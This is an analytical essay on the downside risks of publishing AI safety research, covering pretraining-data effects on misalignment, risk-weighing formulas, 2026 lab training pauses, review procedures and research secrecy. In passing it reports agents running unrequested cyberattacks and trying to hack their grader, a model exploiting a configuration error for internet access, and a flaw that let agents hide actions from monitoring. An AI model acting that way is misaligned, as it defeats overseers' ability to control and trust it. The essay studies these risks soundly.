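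Later alignment training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with positive documents. The model trained with extra negative documents ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data, possibly because it is easier to train away behaviour that a model represents clearly. However, some other ways of adding the negative text caused a lasting increase in misalignment. The positive documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2–4 percentage points and did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

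These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of how an AI agent would act. Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

Even so, these numbers suggest that a single safety paper probably has little effect. The model with extra negative text read about 5.5 billion additional tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 370,000 papers of 15,000 tokens each. The result was a rise of six points on familiar situations and none on new ones. Filtering had a bigger effect, but it removed about 9% of the documents in the main training data, including a lot of fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from research. These results give an author little reason to avoid describing misaligned AI. Many of the helpful documents described it too,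 since they showed an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it.

The exception is a paper that contains information an AI could use. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. One clear explanation might be enough for that, so the number of similar documents is not reassuring. Researchers who write such a paper could ask AI developers to keep it out of their training data while leaving it available to the people who need it.

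## Weighing the downsides against where AI is heading anyway

Authors who find a downside to their work often reply that AI is already heading that way. Hou and Green do this in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. At item 10, they warn of conflicting or severely harmful aims, but call these "almost the default mode for current AI work", which they say is often confused, poorly aligned between levels or deliberately abused. They think malicious people already know how to cause such problems, so describing the problems openly will mostly help people who want to fix them.

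This argument has four premises: current AI is already badly aligned, malicious people have nothing to learn from the paper, well-meaning people can learn from it, and they can act on what they learn. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

### Testing Hou and Green's premises

Hou and Green support their claim about current AI mainly with social media. Companies promote posts that attract likes, comments and shares to earn more from advertising. Promoting these posts also feeds polarisation, and Hou and Green point to Myanmar, where people exploited AI-moderated social media to target minorities. US law didn't prevent this, because it required companies to remove little beyond pirated and criminal material. These examples are good evidence that AI often serves companies at the expense of users and whole societies, but weaker evidence that the outcomes in item 10 are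 close to the default, because an AGI with a very bad aim could do far more damage than a badly moderated social network.

They also say that malicious people already understand the problem at a "tactical, operational, and strategic level". They mention nations and groups that have exploited AI-moderated systems, but name only Myanmar. The claim is believable for states with propaganda departments, and for a framework of four levels with some questions about each. It is less convincing for technical papers, because a government may know that it wants obedient AI and still not have a training method that produces it.

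Well-meaning people supposedly have more to learn, because the constructive side of the idea "seems to have remained implicit until now". But Hou and Green note that Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI risk, had described a similar idea, "multiscale alignment", in a podcast interview in July 2022. He didn't seem to have published it, so they couldn't compare it with their own framework. Well-meaning researchers were already thinking along these lines, so some of the paper's benefit might soon have come from someone else.

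The premise about acting on the knowledge is the weakest. Hou and Green compare the alignment problem to a water balloon that bulges at one level when squeezed at another, so a solution has to work at all four levels. A saboteur needs to disrupt only one level. They also say that governing content moderation internationally isn't feasible, which limits what well-meaning readers can do with the diagnosis.

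The argument probably works for the paper that makes it, since the paper's framework gives a saboteur so little to use. It would be much weaker for a paper that came with working code. It also doesn't consider whether a paper speeds up AI development, which could bring dangerous AI closer even if the paper taught malicious people nothing.

### Three baselines

An author who says that something "would happen anyway" could be comparing the paper with any of these situations:

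- The result never appears. Everything people do with the result then counts as an effect of the paper.
- Someone else publishes it later. The paper's effect is then only the difference made by having the result sooner.
- AI continues on its present course. This tells us how much danger there is for the paper to reduce or increase, but not whether anyone else would have produced the result.

Hou and Green's "default mode" describes AI's present course. To conclude that a particular paper changes little, a reviewer also needs separate evidence that the paper is replaceable, which depends on what other people know or are about to publish.

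In an invented example, a safety team develops a tool that finds misleading examples in training data, to stop models from learning to deceive. The tool also makes AI development 0.5% faster. If a dangerous system would otherwise arrive in 20 months, the tool brings it forward by 0.1 months, or about three days. But if a rival team would have published the same tool six months later, the first team's work adds only the extra speed in those six months, which is 0.03 months, or about a day. The remaining 70% of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

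Researchers have reasons to exaggerate how replaceable their work is, since this excuses work they already want to do. Many also have to convince conference reviewers that their result is new and difficult, then argue in the risk section that somebody else was about to find it. Both can be true, but an author who claims both should name the likely rival and say what they had already done. An estimate from someone who gains nothing from publication would be more reliable.

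A field can underestimate its combined effect even when each team judges its own paper honestly. If three teams are about to publish the same result, each can truthfully say that its own paper makes little difference. But if all three held back, the result might not appear for years. How replaceable a paper is therefore depends partly on whether others would also hold back, and companies often don't know whether they would. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

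### Adding up the effects

A simple formula puts the benefit and the two main kinds of harm on one scale:

Net change in risk = −(*b* × *R*) + *m* + (*r* × *a* × *h*)

- *R* is the risk of existential catastrophe by default, in percentage points.
- *b* is the share of that risk the paper removes.
- *m* is the risk it adds through misuse.
- *a* is how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the result, if nobody else would have produced it.
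- *r* is the share of this acceleration that others would not have caused anyway.
- *h* is the risk that each month of acceleration adds.

A negative total means that the paper makes the world safer. Suppose the default risk is 20 points and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points. Suppose also that the data-checking tool removes 0.1% of the default risk, adds 0.005 points through misuse and speeds up AI as described above. All these figures are invented, and the table shows how the total changes when some of them are different.

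| Assumptions | Benefit | Misuse | Haste | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate (*a* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3) | −0.020 | +0.005 | +0.003 | −0.012 |
| More acceleration and no rival (*a* = 0.5, *r* = 1) | −0.020 | +0.005 | +0.050 | +0.035 |
| Original estimate with *R* and *h* doubled | −0.040 | +0.005 | +0.006 | −0.029 |
| More acceleration, no rival, *R* and *h* doubled | −0.040 | +0.005 | +0.100 | +0.065 |
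| Original estimate, with the rival also supplying 70% of the benefit | −0.006 | +0.005 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| Original estimate, with the rival supplying 70% of the benefit and of the misuse | −0.006 | +0.0015 | +0.003 | −0.0015 |

The tool reduces risk by 0.012 points on the original estimate. If it brings dangerous AI forward by half a month and nobody else would have published it, it increases risk by 0.035 points. If the rival would have published it anyway, the harm from the same half-month acceleration would exactly cancel the benefit.

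Doubling *R* and *h* represents a worse default, with more risk to remove and more harm from each lost month. The good paper then looks better and the bad one worse, but the good paper is still net positive and the bad one still net negative. An author therefore can't justify a paper just by saying that AI is heading for disaster.

The main exception is a paper whose drawback is misuse. If *m* stays the same while the default gets worse, misuse matters less by comparison. With *m* at 0.018, the paper would be slightly harmful under the original estimate (+0.001) but beneficial if *R* and *h* were doubled (−0.016). Hou and Green's argument is strongest in this kind of case, but it fails if a worse default also makes the people who misuse the paper more dangerous.

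*R* and *h* don't have to rise together either. If catastrophe were almost certain whatever anyone did, an extra month would help very little. If the default is bad because alignment is extremely hard, one more paper probably removes a smaller share of the risk, so *b* falls as *R* rises.

The formula is also too generous to the author, because it discounts the haste, but not the benefit, to account for what others would have done anyway. In the example, a rival who would have published six months later would have supplied much of the safety benefit too. If 70% of the benefit would have come anyway, the tool goes from reducing risk to increasing it slightly. If the rival's version would also have led to 70% of the misuse, the tool reduces risk again, but by only an eighth of the original estimate. Applying the same discount to every term shrinks the total without changing its sign. The argument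 that someone else would have done the work therefore helps an author's case only if it applies more to the harms than to the benefits.

The benefit may be easier to replace than the harm. The tool speeds up research from the day it comes out, but its protection matters most when the dangerous system arrives, and by then the rival's version would have been available for 14 months.

The formula also leaves out the decision to launch. A company may accept more risk than is good for everyone else, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose it would launch a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not one with a 12% chance. Research that cuts the risk from 12% to 9% would then lead the company to launch, exposing the world to a 9% risk from a system that would otherwise not have been released.

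### The pace of AI in late 2026

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. He thinks the main reason is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In a later essay, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successors without human involvement, but may be able to soon.

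This affects replaceability in two opposite ways. If AI does more of the research, a rival version of a new technique may appear sooner, which lowers *r* and also makes the benefit easier to replace. But a rival's version would also have less time to be useful. If the dangerous system in the example were four months away, a tool that a rival published in six months would come too late. All of the benefit would then be due to the original paper, though companies would also have less time to adopt the tool.

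Amodei's argument about extra time concerns *h*. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time weren't capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. In his view, trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds current models far more informative and believes that "even an extra year or two" before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of acceleration does much more harm now than it did in 2023.

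He doesn't say how much more. If an extra year or two removed half of the invented 20 points, each month would remove about 0.4 to 0.8 points instead of 0.1. At 0.5 points a month, the data-checking tool in the original estimate would do as much harm as good.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Someone who agrees with him but keeps *R* at 20 points would get a lower *h* than Amodei, because the same reduction takes longer. Someone who also thinks the default is much worse could get the same *h* or a higher one.

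The summer also gave reviewers a new reason to worry about misuse. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A paper that explains how to avoid monitoring could therefore add to *m* even if every human criminal already knows the method, because Hou and Green's premise about malicious people doesn't cover AI agents that learn from the paper.

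Anthropic has its own version of the argument from the default. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if that company didn't exist. Other companies would copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The copied safety practices would count towards *b*, and the extra competition towards *a*.

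A blog post in reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate, and a company can set an example on safety from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, though less effectively. It is also uncertain what would have happened without Anthropic, because its founders would probably have worked on AI elsewhere.

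### What the pauses change

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within a nine-hour span on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

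OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI says it had a "real competitive cost".

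On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that smaller-scale research continues, dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

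Lifland has modelled how far these measures would delay dangerous AI. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after every such model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

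The six-week postponement achieves so little because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The hypothetical data-checking tool would bring dangerous AI forward by about three days if nobody else would have published it. If the model is roughly right, a single safety paper with a side effect of that size could cancel out the benefit of Anthropic's postponement. A compulsory wait would be harder to cancel out, because a technique that speeds up research doesn't shorten a fixed 90-day wait. Strict waiting periods would therefore reduce *a* for many papers.

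Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies have slowed down. The newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The companies are also open about the limits of the slowdown. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. A reviewer should therefore assume that AI will keep advancing, with some delays that may not last.

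These delays also make it more plausible that a safety paper could do harm by reassuring a company into moving faster. Reviewers could often dismiss this worry when few companies were waiting for safety research, but some now are. OpenAI resumed training after fixing its security flaws, and Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security improvements aren't good enough in January. A paper that helped Anthropic finish those improvements two weeks early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by less than a day on Lifland's figures, which may be worth it for safeguards that work. If the safeguards only seemed to work, training would start just as early and the benefit, *b*, would be zero.

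## Whether such reviews work, and what to do when the answer is bad

A written review of a paper's downsides can look like a safeguard without changing anything. Critics raised this worry about the x-risk sheet within weeks of its release. In a July 2022 blog post called *Safetywashing*, published two years before the benchmark study of the same name, Adam Scholl wrote that he expected more people to be tempted to exaggerate how much their projects helped alignment as the field attracted more money and attention. Hendrycks replied that the sheet was meant to address this problem by making authors explain their thinking and collect evidence that they aren't just advancing capabilities.

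A commenter with the username Bird Concept was not convinced, because the sheet reminded them of the safety questionnaires they had filled in for psychology experiments at university. Most students did what they wanted to do anyway, then adjusted their answers just before the deadline so that the faculty would let them proceed. Bird Concept also criticised a sheet that Hendrycks had just put online with a paper on forecasting. The argument in that sheet was that the research could help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI causes. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. They thought that an argument this abstract could be used to claim that most AI papers reduce existential risk. They feared that if sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure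 to say something, which would increase safetywashing.

The reply came from TW123, who worked for Hendrycks and is almost certainly Thomas Woodside. (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Woodside's earlier machine-learning safety research at UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety.) He agreed that people will exploit questionnaires, but thought they could more easily exploit personal influence, blog posts and vague claims. A researcher can tell funders one thing and colleagues another, whereas a sheet gives everybody the same text to argue with. If a paper is mostly about capabilities, its authors have to admit that or write down a contorted argument that others can refute. And because the items are standard, authors can't discuss only the points that suit them.

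The exchange partly supports Woodside, because Bird Concept could object to a particular passage. But somebody has to read the sheet critically, and Woodside conceded that no sheet could help a funder who only looks at the boxes. He preferred to require sheets for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, and would have been a bit worried to see sheets at every conference.

Another commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later decided that he had been looking for work that resembled a contribution to safety. This problem is harder to fix with a form, because someone in his position would give sincere but wrong answers.

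### Reviews that can stop a project

AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which small teams work on safety projects, used downside risk as one of four criteria for choosing project leaders for its early 2025 edition. The organisers told applicants that the most common risk was accelerating AI capabilities, and that they would reject any project they expected to "enhance capabilities more than safety". This standard is looser than the rule Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, since a project that advances both can pass if it advances safety more.

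Applicants had four weeks to improve their first drafts. Everyone who applied on time could have at least one call with an organiser, and the organisers also sought comments from previous project leaders and a few other trusted people. The organisers judged only the revised version. So someone other than the author read the answer while the team could still change its plans.

AI Safety Camp's proposal template includes a question about the risk that a project turns out to be "net negative for the world", for example through capabilities progress or infohazards (information that does harm by spreading). Unlike item 10, the template allows applicants to answer that there is no such risk, provided the worst realistic outcome is that the project achieves nothing.

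Some answers are as short as those on x-risk sheets. One accepted project for 2025 aimed to find out how much more existing models could do with better prompts and supporting software. Its leader wrote only one sentence about risks, saying that new prompting methods might lead to progress in AI capabilities. The plan did include a precaution under another heading, which was to report the results privately to trusted researchers and laboratories.

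Yuqi Sun's draft proposal *Catastrophe Unveiled* aims to bring out rare and potentially catastrophic behaviour in AI agents more efficiently. Sun warns that the project could reveal exploitable capabilities and increase misuse "if not carefully managed". The draft doesn't explain how the team would manage this, and the team plans to publish an open-source repository that includes the algorithm. An outside reader could point out this mismatch in a single comment.

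CAIS has a stricter rule for its computing cluster, and NSF had a narrower one for its safety grants. No figures are known for how many projects any of the three has rejected on these grounds, so it is hard to say how much the rules achieve.

Reviews inside AI companies are harder to observe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have internal panels that discuss how new AI systems are designed and reviewed. NVIDIA's framework, for example, requires an independent committee to approve systems in its highest risk category, although the company's own ethics committee can serve as that committee. These rules cover models, so a paper on a safety technique may never reach such a panel. The same report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

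Companies also review papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The delay might slow the spread of capabilities a little, but a company protecting its lead may also hold back safety findings that its rivals need.

### Evidence from impact statements and ethics reviews

The largest trial of a similar requirement took place in 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on how their work might affect society, for better and for worse. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They classed 185, about 10%, as opting out, usually because the authors had written that the requirement didn't apply to them. Of those 185, 45 were borderline, as were 29 of the statements not classed as opting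 out, so the share could be between 7% and 11% depending on how the borderline cases are classed. The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words and was written partly by co-authors whose main job was to analyse misuse, fairness and energy use. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude method, but the counts suggest that authors preferred to write about benefits.

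*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the attitude in this survey as "nonchalance" and a sense that the statement was a burden.

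In the same paper's sample of 300 statements, bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Ashurst and colleagues also report the environment, interpretability and labour as themes from that paper. None of these themes is about AI arriving sooner. Authors seem to write about the harms their field already discusses, which is an argument for asking a pointed question like item 10.

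After one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors had to indicate whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues think the original requirement came with too little guidance and too little incentive to write a good statement, since authors had to write one but it didn't have to be good. They also warn against judging the requirement on a single year. It was also weak as a review because authors wrote the statements for finished papers, when it was too late to design the research differently.

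Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review starts earlier. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel comments on their answers, and they can't receive the money until they have completed the review. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The review's founders reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt it had influenced the design of their project, and that all were willing to use it again. These are good results for a compulsory procedure, but they rest on what researchers told the people running it.

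The comparison suggests that a review works better when it comes early and someone else controls the money. It doesn't establish this, because the two procedures differed in many other ways and neither study measured whether the review prevented any harm. A funder could learn more by sending a random half of its applications to an outside reviewer and counting how many plans changed in each half.

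An AI reviewer would be cheap, but probably not yet reliable. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong et al., 2026) found that models disagreed strongly about the misuse risk of research proposals, and concluded that human evaluation is essential.

### When a review finds nothing

Human reviewers miss things too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a clean result as proof of low risk and says that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. It also cites research questioning whether red-teaming results are reproducible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss them and that the work is particularly difficult when several AI agents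 interact.

These warnings concern systems that a team can attack. Someone reviewing an idea has only a forecast, so a clean result should count for less. Suppose that 30% of proposals have a serious downside, and that a reviewer notices half of these and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 proposals, 85 pass and 15 of those have a serious downside, so the risk for a proposal that passes is about 18%, down from 30%. A second reviewer with the same success rate would reduce it to about 10%, but only if the two tended to miss different things, which two colleagues from the same laboratory probably wouldn't.

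A review that finds no problems is more useful if the reviewer records which routes to harm they considered and how long they spent on each. Someone with different expertise can then look at the routes the reviewer didn't consider.

### Choices after a bad answer

A team that finds a serious downside has several options short of giving up:

| Choice | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
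| Redesign the project | The harm comes from a part the safety result doesn't need | The new version may answer a less useful question |
| Remove the capability content | A by-product or a passing idea causes the harm | Readers may work out what is missing |
| Share the result privately | A few known people can put it to use for safety | It may leak, and fewer people can find mistakes |
| Delay publication | Defenders need time, or the harm grows the longer the result is public | The result may come too late to help |
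| Drop the project | The harm outweighs the benefit whoever receives the result | Another team may do the same work without knowing the risk |

Redesigning is often the easiest option if the team does it early. Jiminy Cricket, for instance, might have used one of the existing tools for faster text generation instead of modifying a public library. A team can still remove content later, as WMDP and the consistency checks paper both did, but this works badly when the dangerous part is the main result.

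Delaying publication can reduce how much safety research speeds up capabilities while keeping most of the safety benefit. If the team behind the hypothetical data-checking tool waited six months to publish, the tool would speed up work in only the last 14 of the 20 months before the dangerous system, which would arrive 0.07 months early instead of 0.1. Companies would still have more than a year to adopt the tool. The delay would be a mistake if the system were only a few months away.

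A team that drops a project should still tell a trusted reviewer why. Otherwise the next team to consider it will have to find the problem on its own, and might miss it.

### Attempts to keep research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2018 that its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI wanted to avoid helping capabilities research, and it also wanted its researchers to be able to think without considering whether each idea was safe to share.

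At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. By early 2024, it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since much open alignment research has failed too. But outsiders saw too little of the work to tell whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading, or whether criticism would have exposed the problems sooner.

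Conjecture published an information-hazard policy in 2022 that sorted information into secret, private and public. Secret information could go only to named individuals, and private information only to a defined group. Writing down who knows what makes a leak easier to trace and lets a group discuss an idea without guessing who else may hear it. Conjecture was still making the argument behind the policy in 2023, when it published its case against acceleration. There is no known public assessment of how well the policy worked.

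In a 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a less strict approach. They thought the decision depends on how much a given result helps alignment compared with capabilities. Researchers would widely publish work that has little potential to advance capabilities, and would first show work that has a lot of potential to a few trusted people and organisations. This fits the mixed record of interpretability better than a blanket rule would.

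Their proposal leaves the hardest step, judging the potential of a result, to researchers who want to publish it. The field doesn't seem to have adopted a common procedure for this. Interpretability researchers have continued to publish openly, as OpenAI did with its work on the "toxic persona" feature. Some teams may be holding back other results, but outsiders can't tell.

### What secrecy costs

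A safety technique protects people only if the developers of dangerous systems use it, so those developers have to know about it. Researchers can share it with them privately, but these are also the companies best placed to turn it into a more capable product.

Secrecy also makes research worse. Fewer people look for errors, and several groups may spend months on the same dead end. Early-career researchers suffer more than senior ones because they need published work to get their next job, so a strict policy may drive away people worth keeping. Outsiders can't tell an organisation with a dangerous discovery from one with nothing to show, so funders have difficulty judging either.

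A secret can leak even when everyone who knows it means well. If 20 people know a result and each has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing it within a year, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of them will. A team should therefore tell few people and assume that the information will eventually get out.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even without leaks, a result may not stay private if several teams have it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can act alone and has to judge whether acting would do more good than harm. The member with the most favourable estimate acts first, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

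Suppose publishing a technique would do net harm, and each team that has discovered it has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking otherwise and publishing it. If *n* teams decide independently, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, this probability is 10% for one team, 41% for five, and 65% for ten. The increase is smaller if the teams share the same information and so tend to make the same mistakes.

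The three philosophers suggest that people in this position should give some weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision or following the majority. A team about to publish could first consider whether anyone else is likely to have found the result and chosen not to share it. If so, that is some evidence against publishing, though the others may just have found the result uninteresting.

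Teams often don't know who else has made a discovery, and asking around can spread it. A reviewer trusted by several laboratories could notice when more than one team has submitted the same idea and suggest that they decide together whether to publish it. Without such an arrangement, each team may conclude that holding back is pointless because a less cautious team will publish anyway.

Giving every reviewer a veto causes the opposite error. If a paper would do net good, and each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 41% of the time. To keep the most careless or most anxious person from deciding, a laboratory could let a majority of reviewers settle ordinary cases and require wider agreement only when a mistake would be severe and irreversible.
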